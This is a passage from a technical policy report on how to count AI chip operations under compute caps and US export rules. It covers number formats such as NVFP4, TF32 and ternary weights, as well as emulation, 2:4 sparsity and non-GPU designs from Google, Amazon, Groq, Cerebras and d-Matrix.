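The loophole's practical importance depends on the chip. NVIDIA has nearly abandoned fast INT8. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) lists dense INT8 rates of only 150 trillion operations per second for the B300 and 250 trillion for Rubin. (The B300 figure is half the one in Tom's Hardware, which probably includes sparsity.) Google's TPU v6e, by contrast, peaks at 1,836 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 918 trillion in FP8. Under a hardware cap based on FP8 rates, that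 chip would be counted at half its peak INT8 speed. TPP avoids the problem because it counts integer and floating-point operations alike.

A cap could cover "additions and multiplications, in integer or floating-point arithmetic, on the model's weights and the values it processes". The phrase "on the model's weights and the values it processes" excludes supporting operations such as calculating memory addresses, which the wording of California's SB 53 does not exclude.

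### Block-scaled formats

NVFP4 takes up 4.5 bits per number, because each group of 16 shares an 8-bit scale factor. MXFP4, an industry-standard format, uses groups of 32, which lowers the storage per number to

(32 × 4 + 8) / 32 = 4.25 bits

NVFP4 also has one 32-bit scale factor per matrix, but in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix this adds only about two millionths of a bit per number.

For TPP, BIS defines bit length as the largest length among "the inputs to the multiply operation". The numbers enter the multiplier with 4 bits each, so the natural reading gives 4, and the B200 scores 40,000. Using the stored size instead would raise the score to 42,500 for MXFP4 or 45,000 for NVFP4. The chip also multiplies by the scale factors, which are 8 bits long, so treating them as inputs would double the score from 40,000 to 80,000. BIS probably didn't intend this, but it doesn't mention scale factors in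 its notes.

Block-scaled formats such as NVFP4 and MXFP4 are easier to handle in a raw operation count. A group of 16 NVFP4 multiply-accumulates (MACs) takes 32 operations, plus two more to apply the scale factors of the weights and the inputs. Omitting those two lowers the count by about 6%. For MXFP4 the difference is about 3%. MXFP4 scale factors are always powers of two, so applying them only changes an exponent. The standard count of two operations per parameter also omits these scaling steps.

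The simplest fix is to define bit length as the length of each individual number, excluding any scale factor that at least 16 numbers share. Without this minimum, a designer could move most of the information into the scale factors. If each pair of 2-bit numbers shared an 8-bit scale factor, each number would take up (2 × 2 + 8) / 2 = 6 bits but count as only 2.

### Short weights and longer inputs

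Many models store their weights in 4 bits but process inputs of 8 or 16 bits. TPP uses the longer of the two bit lengths. The table compares this rule with three others. The last one uses the bit length at which a multiplier with two equal-length inputs would be the same size as the mixed-length one. It follows Zhang and colleagues in modeling a multiplier's size as the product of its two input lengths.

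| Rule for bit length | 4-bit weight, 8-bit input | 4-bit weight, 16-bit input |
|---|---|---|
| Longer (TPP) | 8 | 16 |
| Shorter | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 10 |
| Same multiplier size | 5.7 | 8 |

For a chip with multipliers built for 4-bit weights and 16-bit inputs, TPP over-counts by a factor of two relative to the hardware. At 1,000 trillion operations per second, the chip would score 16,000, although its multipliers would be about the same size as those of an 8-bit chip that scores 8,000 at the same rate.

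Much of the software for short weights, however, lengthens them and then uses ordinary multipliers. On server processors, the program by Georganas and colleagues converts each stored weight back to a 16-bit number before multiplying. The *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech-recognition system that stores weights in 2 bits and expands them to INT8. In these cases the chip performs 16-bit or 8-bit operations, so TPP's rule gives the correct bit length.

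A bit-weighted cap should not use the shorter length, because an operator with 4-bit weights and 16-bit inputs could then report 4-bit operations and produce four times as many tokens as the cap should allow. The longer length is safer, and the rule should specify that this means the length of the numbers as they enter the multiplier, after any conversion.

Some chips split the longer number instead. Ando and Nakashima (2026), in *Implementation and Evaluation of BitNet Inference on a CGLA by Signed-Int4 Instructions*, divide each 8-bit input into two 4-bit pieces. For example, 93 is 6 × 16 − 3, so a chip can multiply 6 and −3 by the weight separately, shift the first result by four bits and add the second. A raw count of executed operations then records two MACs for each one in the model. A bit-weighted count is the same either way, because two 4-bit MACs weigh as much as one 8-bit MAC.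 A raw cap can avoid the discrepancy by counting one MAC for each weight-input pair, however many steps the chip takes.

### TF32

A TF32 number takes up 32 bits in memory, but only 19 of them enter the multiplication. The choice of bit length doesn't affect a raw operation count, but using 32 instead of 19 overstates TPP by a factor of about 1.7.

Whether TF32 counts as 19 or 32 bits doesn't affect the H100's score, but it could affect another chip's. TF32 has 10 mantissa bits, as many as FP16, so the multiplier can be about the same size, and a designer could make the two formats equally fast. A chip that performs 200 trillion operations per second in either format would score 3,200 in FP16. In TF32 it would score 3,800 at 19 bits and 6,400 at 32, so it would exceed the main export threshold of 4,800 only at 32 bits.

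Under BIS's wording about inputs to the multiply operation, the bit length seems to be 19, but a manufacturer or an official could argue that the instruction's inputs are 32-bit numbers. A clearer definition would be "the number of bits of an input that can affect the product". Padding a number with unused bits would then not change its length.

### Ternary models

Ternary models restrict every weight to −1, 0 or +1. The best-known example is BitNet b1.58, named after the 1.58 bits of information in a choice among three equally likely values. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) explains that such a model doesn't need multiplication because the chip can add the inputs whose weight is +1, subtract those whose weight is −1 and skip the rest. With inputs of 7, 4 and 9 and weights of +1, 0 and −1, the result is 7 − 9 = −2.

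Storing these weights takes slightly more or less than 1.58 bits each, depending on the method. Five ternary weights fit into one byte, because they have 243 possible combinations and a byte has 256. This takes 1.6 bits per weight, or 1.625 when the weights are stored in groups of 128. Georganas and colleagues examined 29 ternary models with up to 235 billion parameters and found that up to 51.5% of the weights were zero. They use one bit to mark whether a weight is zero and a second bit for the sign of each nonzero weight, which takes 1.485 bits per weight in the model with the most zeros.

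None of these figures is the right bit length for the arithmetic, since the inputs usually have 8 or 16 bits. For a ternary model with 8-bit inputs, TPP's longer-input rule gives a bit length of 8, so using 2 would under-count by a factor of four.

A chip that only adds is harder to rate. If a law counts the additions and multiplications a chip executes, a nonzero weight counts as one operation instead of two, and a zero weight counts as none. Georganas and colleagues found that 29.66% of the weights in Bonsai 27B, a ternary model with 27 billion parameters, are zero. An adder-only chip would therefore perform about 19 billion additions per token, while the standard count is 54 billion operations. The rule would under-count by a factor of 2.8, so an operator under a cap of 10^20 operations per second could produce about 5.3 billion tokens per second instead of 1.9 billion. *Platinum* (2025)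 describes a chip design that reduces the additions further by looking up partial sums in a table.

TPP could under-count even more. It measures MACs, and its bit length depends on the inputs to a multiplication, so the manufacturer of a chip without multipliers could claim a TPP of zero. A regulator could reply that adding or subtracting an input has the same result as multiplying it by +1 or −1 and adding the product. The notes should settle this by defining a MAC as any step that combines a weight with an input and adds the result to a total, and counting it as two operations whatever circuit performs it.

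For now, the software described above expands ternary weights and multiplies as usual, so the standard count is accurate. Ternary weights can also bring a negligible gain in arithmetic speed. *TernaryLM* (2026) reports that a small ternary model took 9.41 milliseconds per token on an NVIDIA T4, compared with 9.52 for the 32-bit version. The times were close because both models used the same multiplication software, though the ternary model needed less than half the memory.

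Ternary models now perform well enough that it matters how their operations are counted. In July 2026 PrismML released Bonsai 27B, based on the open model Qwen3.6 27B (PrismML, 2026). According to Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*, the ternary version scores 93.40 in mathematics and 85.96 in coding, compared with 95.33 and 88.74 for the 16-bit original. It loses more on image tasks, instruction following and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps.

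*Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) summarizes earlier work on models with up to 8 billion parameters, which found that models with weights of 2 bits or fewer need more training data before they stop improving. The best results came from spending about 90% of the training budget at full precision, then switching to short weights. A developer who runs a ternary model may therefore have done most of its training in a longer format, so a law needs to allow for different bit lengths in training and inference.

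### High precision from many short operations

Chips can also build a high-precision multiplication from many low-precision ones. Scientific programs often need FP64, but most of the circuitry on AI chips is for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. A family of methods called the Ozaki scheme uses these fast low-precision circuits to produce results with close to FP64 accuracy.

The first version splits each number into short pieces, as in long multiplication, and multiplies every piece of one number by every piece of the other. The second uses remainders. For example, to multiply 23 by 17, it would divide both by 7, 8 and 9 and keep the remainders, which are 2, 7 and 5 for 23 and 3, 1 and 8 for 17. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 6, 7 and 4. The only number from 0 to 503 with those remainders is 391, which is 23 × 17. The real method does this with entire matrices and about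 a dozen or more divisors.

For the more accurate mode of the second version, Uchino and colleagues put the number of short products per FP64 product at 15 with INT8 and 37 with FP8. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues, 2026) extends both versions to FP4. The table shows how much the count of executed operations exceeds the native FP64 count.

| Version and format | Over-count, raw | Over-count, bit-weighted |
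|---|---|---|
| Remainders, INT8 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Remainders, FP8 | 37 | 4.6 |
| Remainders, FP4 | 75 | 4.7 |
| Pieces, FP8 | 121 | 15.1 |
| Pieces, FP4 | 225 | 14.1 |

Language models rarely need FP64, but the same technique works for shorter formats. Hayashi and colleagues show that nine FP4 products can exactly replace one INT8 product. An operator who ran an INT8 model this way would use up a cap on raw operations nine times as fast, and a bit-weighted cap 4.5 times as fast, to produce the same output. This penalizes an unusual choice of hardware but doesn't help anyone evade the cap. Counting the operations in the model's mathematics removes the penalty, because each emulated multiplication counts once.

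Emulation is a loophole in rules that rate hardware by a single long format, as Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) does with 64-bit numbers. NVIDIA's GB300, a version of the B300, has a native FP64 rate of about 1.4 trillion operations per second, which gives it an APP of 0.42 weighted teraFLOPS (WT) if it counts as a non-vector processor. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) measured about 74 trillion FP64-equivalent operations per second on a GB300 using FP8, in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*. That is 22 WT, so APP understates the chip's FP64 performance with emulation by a factor of about 53. A limit of 70 WT would allow 166 of these chips at their native rate, but four using emulation would exceed it.

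Świrydowicz and colleagues work for AMD, which sells chips with fast native FP64, and they stress the method's limits. The GB300 reached 74 trillion only on matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. With 384 rows and columns, it reached 0.39 trillion, slower than native FP64. The large calculation needed about 98 gigabytes of extra memory, and results became inaccurate when the numbers within a matrix differed enormously in size. They estimate that less than 10% of scientific computing would benefit, because most of it doesn't consist of large matrix multiplications. But large matrix multiplications make up most of the work in AI, so these limits would matter less if someone used emulation to get around an AI cap.

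A rule like APP that included emulated rates would need to specify which rate to use. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists a native FP64 rate of 33 trillion operations per second and an emulated rate of about 200 trillion. In *Ozaki 2.5*, Matsuoka (2026) divides the chip's FP8 rate by 37 to get a theoretical ceiling of 473 trillion, but projects only about 235 trillion for large square matrices. One Rubin would have an APP of 9.9 WT at the native rate, 60 WT at NVIDIA's emulated rate or 142 WT at the theoretical ceiling.

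TPP doesn't have this problem, because it uses whichever format gives the highest score. Even at Matsuoka's ceiling, emulated FP64 would give Rubin a TPP of about 30,000, compared with 140,000 for the FP8 operations used to emulate it. Emulation could raise a chip's TPP only if one 64-bit product took fewer than eight 8-bit products, and the known methods need at least 14. A hardware cap should therefore count only the operations a chip's circuits perform directly, in the format that gives the highest TPP.

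## Sparsity: whether skipped multiplications count

The sparse rate on a chip's datasheet includes multiplications that the chip skips. This doubles the published figure for the H100. For chips that specialize in skipping zeros, it can increase the figure tenfold or even thirtyfold, so the choice between dense and sparse rates can matter more than how a rule weights bit length.

### How 2:4 sparsity works

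Suppose a chip has to multiply eight weights by eight inputs and add up the products.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Weight after pruning | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Input | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The 2:4 pattern requires at least two zeros in every group of four weights. The simplest way to create it is to keep the two weights furthest from zero in each group and set the others to zero, which engineers call pruning. Here, this keeps 0.9 and 0.4 in the first group and 0.7 and −0.6 in the second. The developer prunes the weights once, before anyone uses the model.

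The software then stores only the four surviving weights, each with a 2-bit label for its position in the group, as *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) explains. With 8-bit weights, the row takes 4 × 8 + 4 × 2 = 40 bits instead of 64. The labels take up a larger share when the weights are shorter, so with 4-bit weights the row shrinks only from 32 bits to 24.

When the chip processes the row, it uses the labels to select the matching inputs, here the first, third, sixth and eighth, and ignores the rest. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes this selection step in NVIDIA's hardware. The chip calculates

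0.9 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.7 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 5.2

The original weights would have given 5.3.

The chip performs four multiply-accumulates (MACs) in half the time it needs for eight, but the published sparse rate includes all eight. The rate doubles only because half of the multiplications it includes are known in advance to give zero, while the chip's multipliers work no faster.

### Zeros in a matrix and unused experts

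People also use "sparse" for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. The chip performs every multiplication for the experts that the router selects and none for the others. This kind of sparsity needs no special hardware and doesn't change a chip's datasheet rate. The usual estimate of two operations per active parameter already leaves out the unused experts.

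A model can be sparse in both ways. If it has a trillion parameters and uses 100 billion of them for each token, the estimate is 200 billion operations per token. If the developer also prunes every expert to the 2:4 pattern, the chip performs only 100 billion. A cap of 10^20 operations per second allows 500 million tokens per second if the skipped multiplications count, and 1 billion if they don't.

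### Measured speed

The most thorough comparison, *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026), timed sparse and dense arithmetic on three generations of NVIDIA chips. Some tests covered only the linear layers, where the chip multiplies inputs by weights. Others ran a complete 8-billion-parameter model on an H100 using vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models.

| Test | Chip | Speed relative to dense |
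|---|---|---|
| Linear layers, FP8 | L40S | 1.65 |
| Linear layers, FP8 | H100 | 1.42 |
| Linear layers, FP8 | RTX PRO 6000 | 1.33 |
| Linear layers, NVFP4 | RTX PRO 6000 | 1.40 |
| Whole model, FP8, prefill | H100 | 1.27 |
| Whole model, FP8, decode, one request | H100 | 1.18 |
| Whole model, FP8, decode, 64 requests | H100 | 1.16 |
| Whole model, BF16, prefill | H100 | 0.98 |
| Whole model, BF16, decode, one request | H100 | 0.85 |

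None of these speedups comes close to 2. Attention and some other steps take as long as before, which reduces the gain for the whole model. During decode the chip spends much of its time loading weights, so sparsity helps only by shrinking them, in FP8 from 8.5 to 6.1 gibibytes. In BF16 the sparse model was slightly slower than the dense one at prefill and clearly slower at decode with a single request. Qin attributes this to vLLM's sparse software, since another program ran sparse BF16 layers 1.44 times as fast as dense ones on the same chip.

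Sparsity does double the speed of some calculations. *SpenseGPT* (2026) timed the matrix multiplications of a 32-billion-parameter model on a B200. The sparse version was up to twice as fast as the dense one when the chip processed very many tokens at once, but it was sometimes slower when there were few tokens.

Comparing sparse rates with dense rates in a shorter format is also misleading. The H100's datasheet lists the same figure, 1,979 trillion operations per second, for sparse FP16 and dense FP8. In Qin's tests, sparse FP16 layers ran at 0.74 times the speed of dense FP8 layers, and their errors were several times as large. Qin concludes that 2:4 sparsity is worth considering only once a model runs in the shortest format the chip supports. This is the case that matters for a regulator, because an operator who has reached that format has no other easy way to get more from the same chips.

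### Lost accuracy and the cost of retraining

Storing the remaining weights at higher precision doesn't restore the information that pruning removes. For random weights with a bell-shaped distribution, Qin calculates an error of about 36%, whether the remaining weights have 8 bits or 16. Dense 5-bit integers take up the same space as sparse 8-bit integers but have an error of 5.5%.

Developers therefore retrain the pruned model while keeping the zeros in place. The table gives Qin's results for Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The NVFP4 versions use a different sparsity pattern.

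| Version | Perplexity | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| FP8, dense | 6.36 | 55.2% |
| FP8, pruned without retraining | 17.82 | 2.8% |
| FP8, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 30.8% |
| FP8, retrained on 13 billion tokens | 8.19 | 63.2% |
| NVFP4, dense | 6.98 | 46.0% |
| NVFP4, pruned without retraining | 108.83 | 2.0% |
| NVFP4, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 10.22 | 13.2% |

The two retrained FP8 versions have almost the same perplexity, but one solves twice as many problems as the other. The better one is Sparse-Llama, a public model whose developers used more training data, and different data, so the amount of retraining may not explain the whole difference. The test has only 250 problems, so Sparse-Llama's lead over the dense model may be due to chance.

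The NVFP4 results are much worse because, for 4-bit numbers, Blackwell chips divide each group of eight weights into four neighboring pairs and keep two whole pairs, instead of using the ordinary 2:4 pattern. In the row above, the best choice is to keep the first and third pairs. That keeps 0.9 and 0.7 but also the nearly useless −0.1 and −0.2, and it discards 0.4 and −0.6. A model retrained for ordinary 2:4 sparsity can't use this format without losing a third of its remaining weights.

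### Use in serving software

Red Hat (2024) announced fast sparse FP8 software for vLLM in December 2024. vLLM removed its 2:4 support in version 0.19.0, and LLM Compressor, a tool for shrinking models before use, also dropped it in 2026. According to Qin, the maintainers removed it because few users relied on it. Other software can still run 2:4 sparse models. For example, *SparseForge* (2026) tested a pruned Llama-2-7B with NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM.

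Low use today is weak evidence about what operators would do under a cap. An operator who wants more output can now rent more chips, which is easier than retraining a model, but a legal limit on chips would remove that option. Retraining on 13 billion tokens also takes little compute by a large developer's standards. It is about 1% of the trillion tokens that Agrusa and colleagues used in each of their 4-bit training runs.

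The gain would still be modest on an H100. A cap of 10^20 operations per second at dense FP8 rates allows about 50,500 H100s, which could run a model with 100 billion active parameters at up to 500 million tokens per second. If Qin's 27% gain in prefill carried over to that model, pruning would raise that to about 630 million. If the cap used sparse FP8 rates instead, it would allow only 25,300 H100s, and an operator with an ordinary dense model would be limited to 250 million tokens per second.

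### Rubin's adaptive compression

NVIDIA's Rubin could make sparsity much more common. When NVIDIA introduced the chip in January 2026, it described a feature called hardware-accelerated adaptive compression (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and gave a rate of 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for inference. A footnote in NVIDIA's specifications now marks that rate as sparse and the 35,000 trillion for training as dense. This confirms that Rubin's TPP is 140,000 rather than 200,000. The sparse rate is 43% higher than the dense rate, less than the usual doubling.

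At the Hot Chips conference later that year, NVIDIA called the feature adaptive sparsity. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that it uses a more general 2:4 format than Blackwell's. It also reports that the feature skips values close to zero in most of a language model's layers. NVIDIA says most models need no retraining and operators can turn the feature on with one software setting. A related feature drops less important tokens from the attention calculation, which NVIDIA says makes the later steps of attention about twice as fast.

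If these claims hold up, they remove the main obstacle to using sparsity. NVIDIA presented benchmark results in which the sparse version performed close to the dense one, along with a pair of nearly identical images that ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data point". Qin's experiments on older chips were less encouraging. When Qin pruned the inputs to the linear layers while Qwen3-8B was running, the model's GSM8K accuracy was 26 percentage points lower than in a dense 4-bit format. Rubin's method may well be better, but it could still lose accuracy because skipping values close to zero, unlike skipping true zeros, changes the result.

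The name of the feature also matters for a legal definition. NVIDIA still advertises "adaptive compression to boost NVFP4 inference performance", and a manufacturer could argue that a rule about sparse matrices doesn't apply to compression. A rule could avoid this by defining the dense rate as the chip's rate when it performs every multiplication, including those by zero or near-zero values.

### Chips designed to skip zeros

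Some chips accept zeros in any position or in much larger numbers. If a chip could skip every zero at no cost and a share z of the weights were zero, its speed would rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − z)

Half zeros would give a factor of 2, 90% would give 10, and about 97% would give 32.

Cerebras, a US company that makes each of its processors from an entire silicon wafer, designed them to benefit from zeros in any position, according to heise online's *For super AI supercomputers*. The company advertises its latest chip, the WSE-3 Turbo, at 250 petaflops, or 250,000 trillion operations per second. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026) calls this "AI compute" and doesn't mention sparsity, but a specification table published by StorageReview has a footnote that identifies it as a sparse FP16 rate. The dense rate is 25 petaflops, as The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its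 first multi-wafer system* reports. The chip's TPP is therefore

dense: 25,000 × 16 = 400,000

sparse: 250,000 × 16 = 4,000,000

One WSE-3 Turbo equals about 25 H100s by the dense figure. Dividing the sparse figure by the H100's dense TPP would make it 253.

Earlier Cerebras chips show the same factor of ten between sparse and dense rates. xpu.pub (2024) noted it for the previous chip, the WSE-3. For the generation before that, Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gave a rate of 7.5 petaflops, while ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) lists 75 with sparsity. Cerebras claims that the WSE-3 Turbo has 56 times the compute of NVIDIA's B300. That implies about 4,500 trillion operations per second for the B300, which is closer to its sparse 16-bit rate than to its dense rate of 2,500 trillion. If Cerebras used the sparse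 rate, it is comparing a rate based on roughly 90% zeros with one based on 50%. In dense arithmetic, its chip is about 10 times as fast as the B300.

A tenfold gain would need a model in which 90% of the weights are zero. A GPT-3-style model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on an earlier Cerebras system, came fairly close, with 83.8% zeros and no loss of quality. The formula gives a gain of about sixfold at that level, but the operations needed to run the model fell only threefold. A threefold gain would still be large under a cap that used dense rates.

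Moffett AI, a startup in Shenzhen, claimed in its Hot Chips slides (2023) to support up to 32-fold sparsity, meaning that only one weight in 32 is nonzero. EE Times China's *Moffett S40 Computing Card* (2024) repeats the figure for a later product. The company rated its S30 card at 2,800 trillion operations per second, but TechInsights' *Moffett Chip Targets AI Sparsity* puts the actual performance at 88.5 trillion and calls counting the skipped operations a "common marketing trick".

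If those are 8-bit operations, the S30's TPP is 708 at the dense rate and 22,400 at the sparse rate. The dense figure is well below the lowest US export threshold of 1,600, while the sparse figure is higher than an H100's. Even if the operations were 16-bit, the dense TPP would be 1,416, still below the threshold.

The S30's effective performance probably lies between these figures and depends on how many zeros a model can tolerate. If a developer could prune three-quarters of a model's weights without much damage, the S30 could at best match a dense chip that performs 354 trillion operations per second, with a TPP of 2,832 at 8 bits. Moffett itself describes sparsity as trading accuracy for speed. MLPerf's closed division forbids pruning, so Moffett has to submit its sparse results in the open division, as ServeTheHome (2023) reported. Entrants in that division may change the model, which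 makes their results a poor basis for comparing chips.

### Choosing between dense and sparse rates

The table assumes that the S30's rates are for 8-bit operations.

| Chip | Dense TPP | Sparse TPP | Sparse divided by dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 140,000 | 200,000 | 1.4 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 31,664 | 2 |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 400,000 | 4,000,000 | 10 |
| Moffett S30 | 708 | 22,400 | 32 |

Under a cap of 1.6 billion TPP, an operator could have 4,000 WSE-3 Turbos if the chips are counted at their dense rate, or 400 if they are counted at their sparse rate. The 400 chips could perform only 10^19 operations per second on an ordinary model with few zeros, a tenth of the intended limit. If a model has 90% zeros, the 4,000 chips could in theory do the work of a dense system ten times the intended limit. Pruned models are rare, so for now the dense rate is a much more accurate measure of what the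 chips do in practice.

A compromise would be to count chips with 2:4 hardware at a fixed multiple of their dense rate. A multiplier of 1.3 would fit Qin's measurements and raise the H100's TPP to about 20,600. But operators who never prune their models would be allowed almost a quarter fewer chips because of a feature they don't use, and manufacturers would have a reason to disable it. The same multiplier would be far too low for a chip like the S30. A separate multiplier for each design would depend on the share of zeros the regulator assumed, and there is little evidence for choosing that share.

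A regulator could also measure a chip's speed on a standard model, but the result would depend largely on the model chosen. A dense model would show no benefit from the ability of Cerebras and Moffett chips to skip zeros, while a model with 97% zeros would exaggerate it. A fairer test would run the same model at several levels of pruning, record speed and accuracy at each level, and use the highest speed at which accuracy stayed above a set minimum. That is too much work for every chip on the market but reasonable for a few unusual ones.

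The most practical rule for a cap on hardware is therefore to use the dense rate, require manufacturers to publish the sparse rate and the share of zeros needed to reach it, and test any chip whose sparse rate is more than twice its dense rate. The WSE-3 Turbo and the S30 would need testing under this rule, but the H100 and Rubin would not. Chips that can process only sparse matrices need a dense rate too. A 2:4 chip can process a dense row by splitting it into two sparse rows, each with half the weights, so its dense rate is half its sparse rate.

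Counting skipped multiplications is safer for a cap on operations performed. The regulator would use the uncompressed size of each matrix the program processes, so an operator could not double a model's output under the cap by pruning it. Unused experts would still not count, because the program never processes them. However, a model with 90% zeros would use up its allowance ten times as fast as its real arithmetic justifies, and its operator would do better to train a smaller dense model. The count could also exceed the chips' dense ratings. A cluster rated at 10^20 dense operations per second could record up to 2 × 10^20 with a 2:4 model, so a regulator who checks an operator's records against hardware ratings would have to allow for the difference.

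## Inference chips that are not GPUs

A cap on dense operations depends on counting a chip's multipliers, and most chips have them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs account for about 80% of AI accelerator revenue. The main alternatives, from Google and Amazon, also multiply and add in the ordinary way. But some newer designs multiply with electric currents, look up answers in tables, or have a single model's weights built into their circuits. For these, the TPP formula can give a figure that is far too low, or no figure at all.

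### Which chips US law covers

Export entry 3A090 covers chips with "one or more digital processing units". BIS lists ten types as examples in its notes, including tensor processors, neural processors, in-memory processors, programmable logic and application-specific chips. The same TPP thresholds therefore apply to every chip the entry covers, whether or not it is a GPU.

The word "digital" leaves some doubt about whether analog chips are covered, although BIS covered them explicitly in 2022. The original entry's term, "primitive computational unit", was broad enough to include circuits that calculate with light or with the electrical resistance of memory cells. One clause covered digital units and another covered analog ones. For analog units, the exporter multiplied operations per second by 8 instead of by a bit length. For both kinds, each update of an output from N inputs counted as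 2N − 1 operations, however the unit worked inside.

That formula makes sense if N is the number of weight-input pairs, because adding up N products takes N multiplications and N − 1 additions. But BIS also counted each modifiable weight as an input. For a unit with 256 inputs and 256 modifiable weights, N would be 512 and the formula would give 1,023 operations, about twice the 511 the unit actually performs. If the weights were permanently fixed, N would be 256 and the formula would give 511.

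BIS removed both clauses in 2023, when it introduced TPP. The current entry probably still covers most analog AI chips, because they also contain digital circuits and an exporter must add up the TPP of all processing units on the chip. However, the notes no longer include a method for rating the analog part.

### Large arrays of multipliers

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips are the closest to GPUs. Both do most of their computation in systolic arrays. *Sangam* (Kiyawat, Fan et al., 2025) describes these as grids of small processing elements that each perform multiply-accumulates (MACs) and pass data to their neighbors. This lets the chip load a number from memory once and use it many times.

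The peak rate follows directly from the size of the grid. Google's first TPU had 256 × 256 = 65,536 units for 8-bit numbers and ran at 700 million cycles per second:

65,536 × 2 × 700 million = about 92 trillion operations per second

The chip's TPP was about 736. It ran at half speed if one input had 16 bits, which gives 46 × 16 = 736, and at a quarter of the speed if both did, which gives 23 × 16 = 368.

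Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, came out in November 2025. Google lists 4,614 trillion operations per second in FP8 and half that in BF16, so its TPP is 36,912 in either format, 2.3 times that of an H100.

Amazon's Trainium3, which began shipping a month later, is harder to rate because the bit length of TF32 can be read as either 19 or 32. Amazon lists 2,517 trillion operations per second for block-scaled 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 20,136. It also lists 671 trillion for TF32, which gives 12,749 at 19 bits or 21,472 at 32 bits. The highest figure becomes the chip's official TPP, so the TF32 figure counts only if the bit length is read as 32.

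A legal limit falls between those two readings. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review exports to China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and it meets other conditions, including a limit on memory bandwidth. Otherwise, they apply a presumption of denial. Amazon mostly rents out its Trainium chips instead of selling them, so the choice of reading may never matter for this chip, but another manufacturer could easily make one whose two readings also fall on either side of the limit.

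Array chips fall short of their peak for much the same reasons as GPUs. Google researchers ran the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM on 64 TPU v4 chips. The system processed 64 requests at once and generated one token per request every 29 milliseconds, or about 2,200 tokens per second in total. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 2.4 × 10^15 operations per second, about 14% of the chips' 16-bit peak.

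A large array is especially wasteful when there are few requests to process. If a 256 × 256 array takes 256 cycles to load new weights and only eight tokens need them, the multipliers are busy for about eight cycles in 256. Kiyawat and colleagues propose many small 8 × 8 arrays for this reason. They also report that an H100 reaches only about 25% of its peak when one of the matrices has fewer than 128 rows. The definition of an operation works equally well for GPUs and for chips built from these arrays.

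### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

GPUs and TPUs keep a model's weights in separate memory chips. Groq's chips keep them in SRAM, a fast memory on the processor itself that takes up much more space per bit, so a model has to be spread over hundreds of chips. Each chip holds a slice of the model and passes its results to the next. Groq's software works out in advance which step each chip performs in each cycle.

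Groq rated its first chip at 750 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 188 trillion in FP16, so its TPP is 6,000. NVIDIA licensed the technology in December 2025 and rates the next version, Groq 3, at 1,200 trillion in FP8, which makes its TPP 9,600. *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) reports the start of volume manufacturing in August. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), NVIDIA presented the first third-party benchmark of the system that month.

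These chips multiply and add like any others, so TPP measures their arithmetic correctly. But operators buy them largely for their memory. A Groq 3 chip holds 500 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits needs at least 140 of them. Together they have a TPP of about 1.34 million, as much as 85 H100s, although the weights would fit on one H100. An operator with a small allowance might not be able to run the model on Groq chips.

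In return, each user gets answers faster, because memory speed usually limits how fast a chip generates text. Groq demonstrated Llama 2 70B on 576 of its first chips at about 300 tokens per second for one user. That takes 300 tokens per second × 140 billion operations per token = 42 trillion operations per second, or 0.04% of the chips' combined 16-bit peak. The system can serve many users at once, so its total output is much higher.

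Cerebras gets more memory onto one chip by making the chip from an entire wafer. Its WSE-3 holds 44 gigabytes, so Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits needs four of them. In 2024 Cerebras served that model at 450 tokens per second per user, which is about 63 trillion operations per second for each user, compared with a dense peak of 50,000 trillion for the four wafers. As with Groq's chips, one can infer very little from tokens per second per user about how many operations the whole system performs.

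Export law favors on-chip memory, probably by accident. The January 2026 rule sets a memory-speed limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second, but it counts only traffic between a chip and DRAM, the type of memory that normally sits outside the processor. Groq's first chip reads its on-chip memory at about 80,000 gigabytes per second, but it has no DRAM attached, so its speed counts as zero. Its TPP of 6,000 is also under the limit, so the chip passes both performance tests.

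### Chips that calculate inside memory

Another group of designs puts the arithmetic next to the memory cells, so that weights hardly have to move. The US startup d-Matrix does this with digital circuits and rates its Corsair card at 2,400 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 9,600 trillion with 4-bit ones. Halving the bit length quadruples the rated speed, which matches the quadratic model, in which the circuitry a multiplier needs grows with the square of the bit length.

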